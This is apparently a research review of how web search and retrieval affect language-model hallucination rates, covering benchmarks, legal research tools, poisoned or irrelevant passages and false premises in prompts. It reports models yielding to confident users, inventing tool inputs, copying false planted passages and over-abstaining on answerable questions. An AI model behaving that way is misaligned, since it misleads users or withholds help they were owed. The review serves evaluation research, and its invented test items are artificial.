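Retrieval can supply a missing fact, so that the model correctly answers a question it would otherwise have gotten wrong. It can change how often the model declines to answer. It can also change the standard for judging answers, because a judge who sees a citation can check whether the source supports the claim as well as whether the claim is true.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with and without search. With search, it gets 70 right, but 15 of those 70 answers cite a page that does not support them.

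| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 40 | 70 |
| Wrong | 40 | 25 |
| Abstained | 20 | 5 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 40% | 25% |
| Wrong, as a share of attempted questions | 50% | 26% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 67% | 83% |
| Wrong or badly cited, as a share of attempted questions | no citations | 42% |

Search clearly helped this model, but its hallucination rate rose by AA-Omniscience's measure, which is wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly. The rate rose because abstentions fell by three quarters while wrong answers fell by less than half. An evaluator who requires supporting citations only in the search condition would report a small improvement, from 50% to 42%, and miss most of the gain in accuracy.

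Retrieval can raise or lower the abstention rate. If a developer tells the model to answer only from the retrieved documents, it will abstain more often when the search finds nothing. If the developer doesn't, a model that would have abstained without retrieval may instead answer from a page that only looks relevant.

Retrieval can also make some answers worse even when it improves the average. In *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026) ran a 10-billion-parameter model on three sets of 3,600 questions, with and without passages from Wikipedia. Retrieval improved average answer quality in every set, but on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, it lowered the quality score of more than 30% of the answers. Many of the changes were close to zero, so the share of answers that went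 from right to wrong is probably much smaller.

### Short questions and well-documented topics

Short factual questions show the effect of retrieval most clearly, because the judge only compares the reply with a reference answer. Without web access, OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking, which the *GPT-5 System Card* lists as the successor to o3, answered 55% of SimpleQA's questions correctly and 40% wrongly, according to Wizwand's leaderboard *Fact-seeking Question Answering on SimpleQA no web*. With web search, it answered 95.1% correctly, which Fan and colleagues cite as a sign that the benchmark is saturated. Wrong answers and abstentions combined make up the remaining 4.9%. Since about 3% of SimpleQA's items are probably faulty, a better model has little left to gain.

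Longer answers about well-documented topics leave less room for improvement, because a strong model already gets most of the facts right. OpenAI tested its models on two sets of LongFact prompts, which require long answers about concepts and objects, and on FActScore prompts, which require biographies. The rates for gpt-5-thinking come from OpenAI's charts *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

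| Test | Without browsing | With browsing |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| LongFact, objects | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| FActScore | 3.7% | 1.0% |

Weaker models benefited more from browsing. On FActScore, the hallucination rates of seven models ranged from 3.7% to 37.7% without browsing. The chart with browsing includes only five of them, with rates from 1.0% to 5.7%. Large differences between models in a closed-book test may therefore mostly reflect how much each model has memorised.

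Low rates on these tests do not mean similarly low rates in ordinary use. When OpenAI tested gpt-5-thinking on prompts from real ChatGPT traffic, also with browsing on, 4.5% of its claims were incorrect, several times its rate on any of the three benchmarks.

### HalluHard: long answers with required citations

Fan and colleagues built HalluHard, released in February 2026, to stay difficult for models that can search. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, scientific research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Most of the legal questions come from the set that Magesh and colleagues wrote. Half of the research questions concern little-known papers, with 5 to 30 citations, and half concern papers with more than 1,000. The programming questions cover Python, R, Scala and Elixir.

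Each conversation has three turns. After the model answers the opening question, another language model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims. To save money, the researchers ran 100 opening questions in each of the three citation-based fields and sampled five claims per answer, for up to 1,500 claims per field. They ran all 200 programming questions.

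For law, research and medicine, a program extracts claims that come with a citation. The judge, built on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, searches the web for each claim, opens the relevant pages and PDFs, and grades the reference and the content separately. The reference fails if the judge cannot find the cited work or if any detail of the citation is wrong. The content fails if the source does not fully support the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination.

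Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the judge checks the whole answer for packages, functions or installation commands that do not exist. If it finds one, the entire answer counts as a hallucination. The average over the four fields therefore combines three per-claim rates with one per-response rate.

To check the judge, two postgraduate students labelled about 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. They agreed with each other on 93.5% of the reference verdicts and 92.5% of the content verdicts. The judge matched their consensus on 97.0% and 87.9%, respectively, compared with 94.0% and 81.8% for SAFE, an older automatic checker that uses only the snippets on a search results page. In law, another annotator reviewed 100 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 94% of the reference verdicts and 86% of the content verdicts. Many disagreements about content were over how closely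 a claim has to follow the wording of its source. The judge can also reject a reference over a minor error, as it did when the model gave an article's last page as 644 instead of 645.

Fan and colleagues tested two models with and without web search.

| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
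| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average hallucination rate for Opus and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT, so Opus's rate fell below GPT's. The comparison excludes Google's Gemini because the judge could not open the links its search tool returned, and the open-weight models because they had no built-in search.

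The rate rose in two cases, programming for Opus and law for GPT, but both increases could be chance. Two runs can easily differ by 5 percentage points with 600 programming answers, and by more than 3 with about 1,500 legal claims. Claims from the same conversation also tend to fail together, which widens these margins. Most of the increase for Opus came from Elixir, a little-used language, where its rate rose from 23.3% to 32.0%. GPT's rate fell in all four programming languages. In law, GPT's reasoning effort affected the rate more than search did. Raising effort from medium to high, without search, lowered the rate from 33.5% to 25.7%.

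In the three fields with citations, models hallucinated more as the conversation went on, partly because they repeated their own mistakes. In research conversations, each model repeated between 4% and 20% of its incorrect first-turn references in later turns. In programming, hallucination rates fell as the follow-up questions became narrower.

### Wrong references and unsupported claims

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues report reference failures and content failures separately. Search cut reference failures from 38.6% to 7.0% of claims for Opus and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT. Content failures fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus and from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT.

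These figures overlap because the judge's published instructions for law require it to fail the content whenever the reference fails, and the instructions for research are similar. Subtracting the reference failure rate from the total rate gives the share of claims that cite a real source correctly but misstate its content.

| Model, research questions | Reference failed | Reference correct, claim unsupported | Total |
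|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |

For GPT, almost all the improvement came from better references. It still attached unsupported claims to real papers about as often as before, while Opus also halved that kind of error.

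Fan and colleagues offer two explanations for the errors that remained with search. Many papers exist mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from their search results, although the judge could. A model may therefore have read only an abstract and added details that the full paper does not support. Claude also cited encyclopedias and similar works more often, while GPT cited more research papers. Some of Claude's advantage may come from citing pages it could read in full.

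Without search, a model has to cite from memory, and HalluHard counts a true statement as a hallucination if the page range is wrong. So the 84.0% for Opus without search does not mean that 84% of its claims about research were false. Part of the drop to 29.6% with search comes from copying citation details off a web page instead of recalling them, and HalluHard cannot separate that from an improvement in the truth of the claims. This does not apply to programming, where the judge ignores citations and checks only whether the things a model refers to exist.

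### Commercial legal research tools

Companies that sell legal databases have promoted retrieval as a cure for hallucination. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". An executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, said that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero" in its product.

In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues put 202 questions to three such products. They had registered the questions publicly beforehand so that they could not pick those that produced errors. Of the questions, 80 were on general legal research, 70 were on points that vary by place or have changed over time, 30 were on simple facts and 22 rested on a mistaken premise (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024, preprint). For comparison, they gave the same questions to OpenAI's GPT-4 without any documents.

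The researchers graded every response by hand. They called a response hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete. Only a correct answer with valid citations counted as accurate. A fourth person, working from the written rules alone, agreed with the original grades on 85.4% of a sample of 48 responses.

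| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 45% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on the same share of questions, but Ask Practical Law AI gave far fewer complete responses, and nearly half of those were hallucinated (last column, calculated from the published figures). It searches only articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers, not court decisions or statutes, so it often found nothing that answered the question.

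All three tools hallucinated on a smaller share of the questions than GPT-4. For the two Thomson Reuters products, much of that advantage came from answering less often. When they answered, their responses were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. The comparison may also overstate the tools' advantage, because the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which discourages it from declining to answer. And because it compares finished products with a general model, it cannot isolate the effect of retrieval. HalluHard does this by switching search on and off.

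Longer answers probably contributed to Westlaw's higher rate. They averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI, and one false statement was enough for a whole response to count as a hallucination. Westlaw's tool also made more errors in interpreting its sources. Magesh and colleagues found reasoning errors in 61% of its hallucinated responses, compared with 28% for Lexis+ AI, which more often went wrong by retrieving the wrong documents.

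HalluHard's rates for law, 33.0% and 35.6% with search, are hard to compare with Westlaw's similar 33% because they count claims instead of whole responses. HalluHard's judge checks whether the cited case supports the claim, so an accurate summary of an overruled case can pass. Magesh and colleagues also required the case to be good law. They failed Lexis+ AI for presenting a California decision as valid while citing the later case that had overturned it.

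### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study, in May 2024, covered Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) objected that the "nearly zero" claim was about the Westlaw product, which the researchers had not tested. In a statement printed in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), Thomson Reuters said that Ask Practical Law AI was never meant for researching statutes and court decisions, and that Westlaw's tool was the right one for that.

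Both objections were fair, though Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access to the Westlaw tool and granted it only after the first results came out. The Westlaw tool gave accurate answers about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, but it also hallucinated about twice as often.

Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management, replied for Thomson Reuters that the company's own tests showed about 90% accuracy on the questions customers actually ask. Dahn suggested that the researchers had used types of questions that the product rarely or never receives. Magesh and colleagues agree that their questions are not a representative sample. They chose difficult ones to test whether retrieval had solved the problem as advertised.

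Both figures could be right for their own mix of questions. Accuracy was highest on questions with a mistaken premise, and hallucination remained common in general legal research, so trick questions do not explain the gap. The general research questions include some from the bar exam, which practising lawyers may seldom type into Westlaw. Dahn's reply describes how lawyers graded the company's tests but includes neither the questions nor the grading rules, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the difference comes from easier questions and how much from more lenient grading.

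LexisNexis disputed the meaning of "hallucination". In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses at More Than Three Times the Rate of Thomson Reuters Product*, the company said it promises hallucination-free linked citations, not perfect answers. By this definition, a citation passes if the link leads to a real document. Magesh and colleagues answer that a tool could then cite *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question and still count as free of hallucination. *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (Dahn, 2024) proposes using "errors" instead, because people often take "hallucination" to mean only fabrication. A broader standard that also counts errors other than fabrication is more useful to lawyers, since a real case that says the opposite of what the tool claims is harder to spot than a case that does not exist.

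The figures are also old. LexisNexis released a second generation of its tool soon after the tests, and LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading the study with caution for this reason. Magesh and colleagues saw Lexis+ AI's answers change even during the tests. They could not tell whether the vendor had changed the model or the system around it, and they did not know the temperature or search settings of any of the three tools.

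## When the retrieved material is missing, irrelevant or wrong

A live search finds good pages for some questions and poor ones for others, so an evaluator who only compares results with search on and off mixes these cases together. Several researchers have separated them by choosing the documents themselves. They compare a model's replies when it receives no documents, documents that contain the answer, true documents that do not help, or documents with false content.

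The right behaviour in each case depends on whether the prompt lets the model use what it learned in training.

| Supplied text | Model may use its own knowledge | Model must answer only from the text |
|---|---|---|
| None | Answer if it knows, otherwise abstain | Abstain |
| Contains the answer | Give the answer | Give the answer |
| True but irrelevant | Answer if it knows, otherwise abstain | Abstain |
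| False | Answer from its own knowledge, or abstain | Give the false answer |

The instruction explains the odd-looking last cell. It allows only the text as evidence, so the correct answer under that instruction is the text's false claim.

### No documents

For *In RAG We Trust?*, Fasolino (2026) ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B three times on each of 49 queries about well-known subjects and varied the text in the prompt. The retrieval system supplied three passages per query from a collection of short factual sentences, to which Fasolino had added ten fuller passages. The last column is calculated by subtraction.

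| Supplied text | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 0% | 16.3% |
| Retrieved passages, unaltered | 77.6% | 12.2% | 10.2% |
| Irrelevant passages | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The model was about six percentage points more accurate with no documents than with the retrieved ones. It answered eight questions correctly without documents but not with retrieval, and for these questions the search had failed to find the relevant passages. When asked what team Kaepernick played for, it answered the San Francisco 49ers without documents but "Not enough information" with the retrieved passages.

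Retrieval lowers the hallucination rate as AA-Omniscience defines it, which is wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly. The rate is 100% with no documents, because the model never abstained, and 45% with retrieved passages. It is 0% with irrelevant passages, where the model got nothing right.

Fasolino points out that the comparison changed the instruction as well as the documents. With passages in the prompt, the model had to answer "based ONLY on the provided context". That instruction makes no sense without context, so the closed-book prompt told the model to use its own knowledge. Separating the two effects would take another condition, with passages in the prompt and permission to use outside knowledge. The test also favours closed-book answering, since the model already knew most of the facts. The 49 queries include only 37 different questions.

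It is hard to tell in advance which questions retrieval will help. When Dado and colleagues tried to predict this, methods that used only the question and statistics about the document collection failed completely. Methods that also used the retrieved passages and the model's answers did best.

### Documents that contain the answer

Fasolino's unaltered passages did not always contain the answer. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a text sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question, and insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The definition doesn't require a reference answer, so a text that supports a false answer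 also counts as sufficient.

Joren and colleagues labelled 115 difficult pairs of questions and texts by hand and sorted the replies of five models, all from 2024.

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Sufficient: abstained | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
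| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8% | 4.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

Even when the text was sufficient, the models gave wrong answers 3% to 25% of the time. Claude made the fewest errors with sufficient text, and GPT-4o made the fewest with insufficient text. The comparison used only 63 pairs with sufficient text and 52 without, so gaps of a few percentage points are weak evidence of a real difference between models.

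Newer models sometimes make the opposite mistake and abstain when the text contains enough information to answer. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a test in Japanese and English, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 25.9% of the questions that the documents could answer, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5 and 4.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The same caution helped when documents contradicted each other. Claude identified the conflict and abstained every time, while many other models relied on a single source. In *Less but Sufficient* (2026), GPT-5 abstained on 17.3% of unambiguous family-relationship puzzles whose text was sufficient, and on 32.3% when it reasoned first.

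Benchmarks that supply documents often include questions that the documents don't give enough information to answer. Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro sort the questions in three benchmarks by whether the supplied text was sufficient, after finding that it matched their hand labels 93% of the time. The text was insufficient for 55.4% of the questions in Musique, which require combining two to four facts, and for about 23% of those in FreshQA, which supplies hand-picked web pages. A single hallucination rate on either benchmark therefore combines misreadings of sufficient text with guesses made from insufficient text.

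### True documents that do not contain the answer

Fasolino's model abstained in all 147 runs when given three true but off-topic passages, although it had answered 84% of the same queries correctly from memory. The prompt allowed only an answer drawn from the passages or the reply "Not enough information", so the model was following its instructions when it abstained. It scored 0% for both accuracy and hallucination.

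Other models follow such instructions less strictly, or receive none. On the larger benchmarks, Joren and colleagues found that models given insufficient text tended to answer wrongly more often than they abstained, especially on questions that combine several facts. On the hand-labelled pairs, every model abstained more often than it answered wrongly, so the balance depends on the questions. The leading models also correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient text in the larger benchmarks. They already knew some of the answers, some questions had only two possible answers, and for others the text supplied one fact the model lacked.

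Adding documents made these models abstain less overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o's barely changed. Joren and colleagues suspect that any supplied text makes a model more confident. But a model can abstain less without giving more wrong answers. On Musique, retrieval cut the abstentions of a small model, Mistral 7B, from 29.8% to 11.8%, and its wrong answers fell from 63.6% to 59.4%. On HotpotQA, its abstentions rose a little and its wrong answers fell from 60.4% to 44.2%.

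Retrieved text that nearly answers a question is riskier than text that omits the answer, because models are less likely to abstain. *CLADE* (2026) compares pages that omit a fact with pages that give only its broader category. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 83.8% of questions when the page omitted the fact and 55.3% when it gave the category. Averaged over three small models, pages that omitted the fact raised abstention by 28.5 percentage points over closed-book answering, while pages that gave the category raised it by 14.7.

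A document can also answer a slightly different question. In *MisleadQA*, for example, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) asked for a state's minimum wage on a given date but supplied the true figure for another year. They tested six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain, and counted only questions that each model answered correctly without documents. They then repeated the test with an instruction to use only text that applied to the question, ignore outside knowledge, and abstain if no text applied.

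| True text about another year, place or person | Correct | Abstained | Misled by the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction on how to use the text | 57% | 12% | 29% |
| "Use only applicable text" instruction | 7% | 78% | 15% |

The instruction halved the misled answers, but it also raised abstentions by 66 points and lowered correct answers by 50 points. Even when the right document was there, it reduced accuracy from 98.7% to 91.3%. The difficulty is partly that models often fail to notice the mismatch. When asked separately whether the text applied to the question, they recognised that it did not in only 62% of cases, and even then they chose the misleading answer 20% of the time.

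Irrelevant text can also make it harder for a model to use the relevant text. *URAG* (Nguyen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B ten retrieved documents per multiple-choice question, then added ten random irrelevant ones. The prompt again told the model to use only the supplied text. These are the accuracies for the simplest retrieval method.

| Task | No retrieval | Ten retrieved documents | Ten irrelevant documents added |
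|---|---|---|---|
| Completing Python code (ODEX) | 88% | 86% | 85% |
| Matching a description to a code change (LCA) | 21% | 76% | 22% |
| Checking facts in a conversation (DialFact) | 47% | 72% | 47% |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that irrelevant text does less harm when the model already knows the subject well. The figures are consistent with this, but retrieval had not helped with Python code, so there was no gain for irrelevant text to remove. On the other tasks, accuracy fell back almost exactly to the level without retrieval. In some cases, the useful documents may have been missing from the prompt. One of the other retrieval methods, which showed the same drop on LCA, cuts the combined text at 4,000 tokens, so the extra documents could have pushed the useful ones out.

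These accuracies can't be converted directly into hallucination rates. The coding questions offered no way to abstain, so every failure was a wrong answer. DialFact offered "Not enough information" as a verdict, and choosing it wrongly was an error of excess caution.

### Documents with false content

In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan gave three small models five passages per question. The passages contained the answer, lacked it, or included a passage that supported a planted false answer. The table shows how often the models answered at all, averaged over the three models and two sets of questions. The middle column is calculated from the separate results.

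| Method | Answer in the passages | Answer missing | False answer planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only from the passages | 92% | 6% | 58% |
| Also abstain if they are insufficient | 79% | 0.3% | 42% |
| Also reason about sufficiency first | 79% | 0% | 38% |
| Also abstain if a confident closed-book answer disagrees | 33% | 0.1% | 13% |

An instruction to abstain almost eliminated answers when the evidence was missing, but 42% of the questions with a planted falsehood still got an answer. Joren's definition helps explain the difference, because it counts a passage with a false answer as sufficient, so an instruction to abstain when the text is insufficient does not apply. Across all five of Setiawan's methods (the table leaves out a second version of the closed-book check), 60% of the answers repeated the planted falsehood, 36% were wrong in some other way and 4% were right.

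Comparing each answer with the model's memory caught most of the falsehoods, but the models then answered only a third of the questions that came with good documents. They abstained on half of those they had previously answered correctly.

Without documents, the models could answer only 12% of the questions in this test correctly, so in most cases they had nothing to check the false passage against. But Wang and colleagues used only questions that their models had answered correctly from memory, and a single false statement still switched 75% of the answers to the false one. Instructing the models to use only applicable text lowered this only to 69%, and it could hardly have done more, since following that instruction means giving the false answer.

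Adding a document with the right answer alongside the false one reduced the share of misled answers from 75% to 21%. When the false document came first, 38% of answers were wrong, compared with 4% when the correct one came first. Two evaluators could therefore supply the same two documents in a different order and report very different rates.

Fasolino also altered facts in the retrieved passages while keeping them fluent. Among runs that had been correct with the original passages, 36% failed after one altered passage, 54% after two and 72% after three. These failures include abstentions, so the percentages are not hallucination rates. Abstentions rose from 35% of all runs with one altered passage to 63% with three, and the altered fact appeared in at most 24% of replies. More than half of the replies containing it did not commit to an answer. Fasolino replaced an earlier version of the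 study because its baseline, which should have used only original passages, contained an altered one.

A judge that checks answers only against the supplied text will pass a falsehood copied from it, just as it would pass "Mars" in the Olympics example.

### Reports about other patients

A retrieved document can be accurate about one case and wrong about another. In *When Retrieval Hurts*, Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues (2026) had LLaVA-1.5, a general model that takes images and text, write reports on 100 chest X-rays. The model worked from the image alone, then with reports on similar X-rays of other patients, and then with deliberately mismatched reports.

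A labelling program marked which of 14 conditions each report described as present, and the researchers compared these findings with the reference report for the same X-ray. A generated report counted as hallucinated if it contained a finding that the reference lacked. They also calculated clinical F1, which combines precision P (the share of generated findings that are in the reference) with recall R (the share of reference findings that the model reported):

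$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when both P and R are high.

| | Image only | Relevant reports | Mismatched reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports with an unsupported finding | 32% | 80% | 98% |
| Reports with an unsupported finding that also appears in the supplied text | 0% | 76% | 98% |
| Clinical F1 | 0.201 | 0.402 | 0.043 |

Relevant reports doubled clinical F1 but also multiplied the hallucination rate by 2.5. This is possible because F1 rises with correct findings, while a single unsupported finding makes a report count as hallucinated. If the reference lists two findings, a generated report that lists no findings has an F1 of 0 and no hallucination. A report that lists both and adds an unsupported third has an F1 of 0.8 and counts as hallucinated. In 55 of the 100 cases, retrieval recovered a correct finding that the image-only report had missed.

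The supplied reports mention many findings, so some of the overlap could be accidental. To check, Idoko and colleagues compared the image-only reports with the documents the model would otherwise have received. An unsupported finding matched in 18% of cases, far below the 76% and 98% when the model received the documents. This comparison somewhat favors their conclusion, because the image-only reports contained fewer unsupported findings that could match. Of the 32 that had any, 18 matched by accident. At that rate, about 45 of the 80 hallucinated reports in the relevant condition would match by accident, compared with the 76 that did match.

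Copied wording strengthens the case. When the model was given relevant reports, 95% of its own reports contained a run of at least eight words that appeared in the supplied text but not in the reference. None of the reports generated from the image alone did. Some of the copied passages described another patient's medical devices or surgery.

The retriever caused much of the problem because it matched images mainly by anatomy and how they were taken. For 24 of the 28 X-rays without a labelled condition, it returned at least one report that described disease. A collection larger than the 400 reports used here might contain better matches, and a model trained for radiology might copy less from the retrieved reports.

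### Why the same document can lead to abstention or fabrication

Fasolino, Setiawan, and Wang and colleagues all tested Llama 3.1 8B, so their results allow a comparison of instructions and documents on nearly the same model.

| Supplied text | Instruction | What Llama 3.1 8B did |
|---|---|---|
| Off-topic passages (Fasolino) | Answer only from the text | Abstained in 100% of runs |
| Related passages without the answer (Setiawan) | Answer only from the text, abstain if insufficient | Abstained on 99% to 100% of questions |
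| True statement about another year, place or person (Wang and colleagues) | None on how to use the text | Gave the misleading answer to 26% of questions |
| One false passage among five (Setiawan) | Answer only from the text, abstain if insufficient | Answered 28% or 74% of questions, depending on the set |
| One false statement (Wang and colleagues) | None on how to use the text | Gave the false answer to 78% of questions |

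A strict instruction makes the model abstain when the text plainly lacks an answer, but it does little to prevent errors when the text contains a wrong one. Results also depend on the task. Setiawan's 74% comes from Natural Questions, where most answers rest on a single fact, and the 28% from HotpotQA. A planted falsehood in HotpotQA often contradicts the other facts needed for the answer, which may help the model detect it. Fasolino's alterations sometimes left similar contradictions in the text, which may be why the model abstained so often. LLaVA had to write a report whatever it received, so it could hardly abstain entirely.

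Models also differ under identical conditions. Given the same planted falsehoods and instruction to abstain, Phi-4-mini answered 43% of the Natural Questions items and Llama answered 74%. The true but misleading statements misled OLMo-2-13B on 73% of questions and the five other models on 16% to 26%.

In ordinary use, the search engine determines which of these conditions applies. Rewording a question can bring back different documents, and Roig found that longer documents can themselves increase fabrication. An evaluator who tested Llama only with missing evidence would report a hallucination rate near zero, even though a user whose search returned one convincing false page could get a wrong answer most of the time.

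## False premises and invented details in the prompt

A user can mislead a model just as a retrieved document can. Fan and colleagues made up the name Mount Everbriar for a test. A question about the mountain's official elevation assumes that it exists, so a model that accepts the premise has to invent a number.

When a prompt asks for the height of an invented mountain, the first few words of the reply usually determine whether the model fabricates an answer. Once it has written "Mount Everbriar rises to", nearly all the probability for the next token falls on numbers, and every number is wrong because the mountain doesn't exist. Changing the temperature at that point only changes which wrong number the model gives. To avoid the error, the model would have to open differently, perhaps with "I know of no mountain by that name", but that opening is less likely because questions worded this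 way nearly always have an answer.

Researchers plant falsehoods in prompts in several ways, and each calls for a different reply.

| Falsehood in the prompt | Example | Good reply |
|---|---|---|
| Invented entity | A request for code that uses dotenv-vault-lite, a package that does not exist | Point out that there is no such package |
| Invented detail in a realistic account | A patient's case that mentions a lab test called "serum neurostatin" | Discuss the real findings and question the test |
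| False claim stated with confidence | "I firmly believe that", followed by a common misconception | Reject the claim or express doubt |

A question about an invented entity has no right answer, whereas a reply to a patient case that includes an invented test can be mostly sound and still accept the test as real. When the false premise is a common misconception, the correction was probably in the model's training data, so the prompt mainly tests whether the model will contradict the user.

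### One invented detail in a medical case

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, used 300 simulated patient cases that physicians had validated. Each case contained one fabricated lab test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition. Six models answered every case once at default settings, once with a mitigation prompt, and once at temperature 0, for a total of 5,400 replies.

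A reply counted as a hallucination if it endorsed the invented detail, elaborated on it or treated it as valid, according to Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025). A reply counted as safe if it expressed uncertainty, flagged a possible error or left the detail out.

Members of the same team then tested GPT-5 in *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025). They again inserted one fabricated detail into each case and counted the replies that adopted or elaborated on it. The third row of the table is calculated from the first two.

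| | Default | With a mitigation prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the six models | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4o, the best of the six | 53% | 23% |
| Mean of the other five | 69% | 48% |
| GPT-5, follow-up test | 65% | 7.67% |

The mitigation prompt reduced errors in every case, but by very different amounts. The average rate fell by a third, while GPT-4o's fell by more than half. The other five models still accepted the invented detail about half the time. One of the senior researchers said that the prompt cut errors "nearly in half", which is roughly right for GPT-4o but overstates the average reduction. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o by default but better with a mitigation prompt.

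That comparison assumes the two models received the same prompt, which is uncertain. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes the first study's prompt as a one-line caution that the information might be inaccurate. HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* adds that it told the model to use only clinically validated information and to acknowledge uncertainty instead of speculating. The abstract of the GPT-5 study mentions "a single mitigation prompt" but does not quote it. If the second prompt was more forceful, some of the gap between 23% and 7.67% is due to the wording rather than the model.

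The first prompt also combined a warning about the input with instructions about the answer. Either could have produced the improvement, so a developer who copied only the warning might see a smaller effect.

Setting the temperature to 0 did not significantly reduce hallucinations, as one would expect if the model's most probable reply already accepts the invented detail. Short versions of the cases produced slightly more hallucinations than long versions with the same medical content.

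### Confident users and short answers

How a user presents a falsehood can change how likely a model is to accept it. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025), a set of safety tests from Giskard AI, gave 17 models false or controversial claims in English, French and Spanish. The user's tone ranged from unsure ("Could it be true that...") to confident ("Many people seem to agree that...") to very confident ("I firmly believe that..."). Three language models judged by majority vote whether each reply rejected the claim or expressed uncertainty.

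Ten of the 17 models were significantly worse at rejecting claims when the user sounded more confident, with accuracy falling by up to 15%. The other seven showed no significant change.

Instructing models to be brief raised hallucination rates slightly more. Le Jeune and colleagues compared neutral system prompts (standing instructions to the model) with ones such as "Answer the question briefly". Some questions came from satirical articles and misleading forum posts. One asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National party won the elections. A model answered that Italy would send Carabinieri under a confidential agreement called the "Colère" plan.

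The instructions to answer concisely significantly reduced resistance to misinformation in 11 of the 17 models, by up to 20%. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that a short reply leaves no room to explain why the question is wrong. An evaluator who asks for very short answers to make grading easier can therefore raise the hallucination rate on questions with false premises. Telling the model that it may reject the question might offset this, much as some benchmarks tell models that they may admit ignorance.

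The format of a task can also carry a false premise, even when the user says nothing false. In another part of *Phare*, models had to call software tools that require particular inputs, such as a restaurant finder that takes map coordinates. The list of required inputs implied that every value was available. When the user left one out, models tended to invent it rather than refrain from making the call. Missing values reduced accuracy more than any other change to the request.

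### Invented packages and misspelled names

Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, wrote 270 impossible programming requests. Some named a package or feature that does not exist. Others asked for something mathematically impossible, such as counting the distinct items in a stream exactly with a fixed amount of memory. The researchers also wrote 91 solvable requests by making small edits to impossible ones, such as replacing an invented package with a real one that does the same job.

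Each of 17 open-weight models received all 361 requests once, nearly always at temperature 0. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the replies using a note that explained why each request was impossible. Its judgments agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 138.

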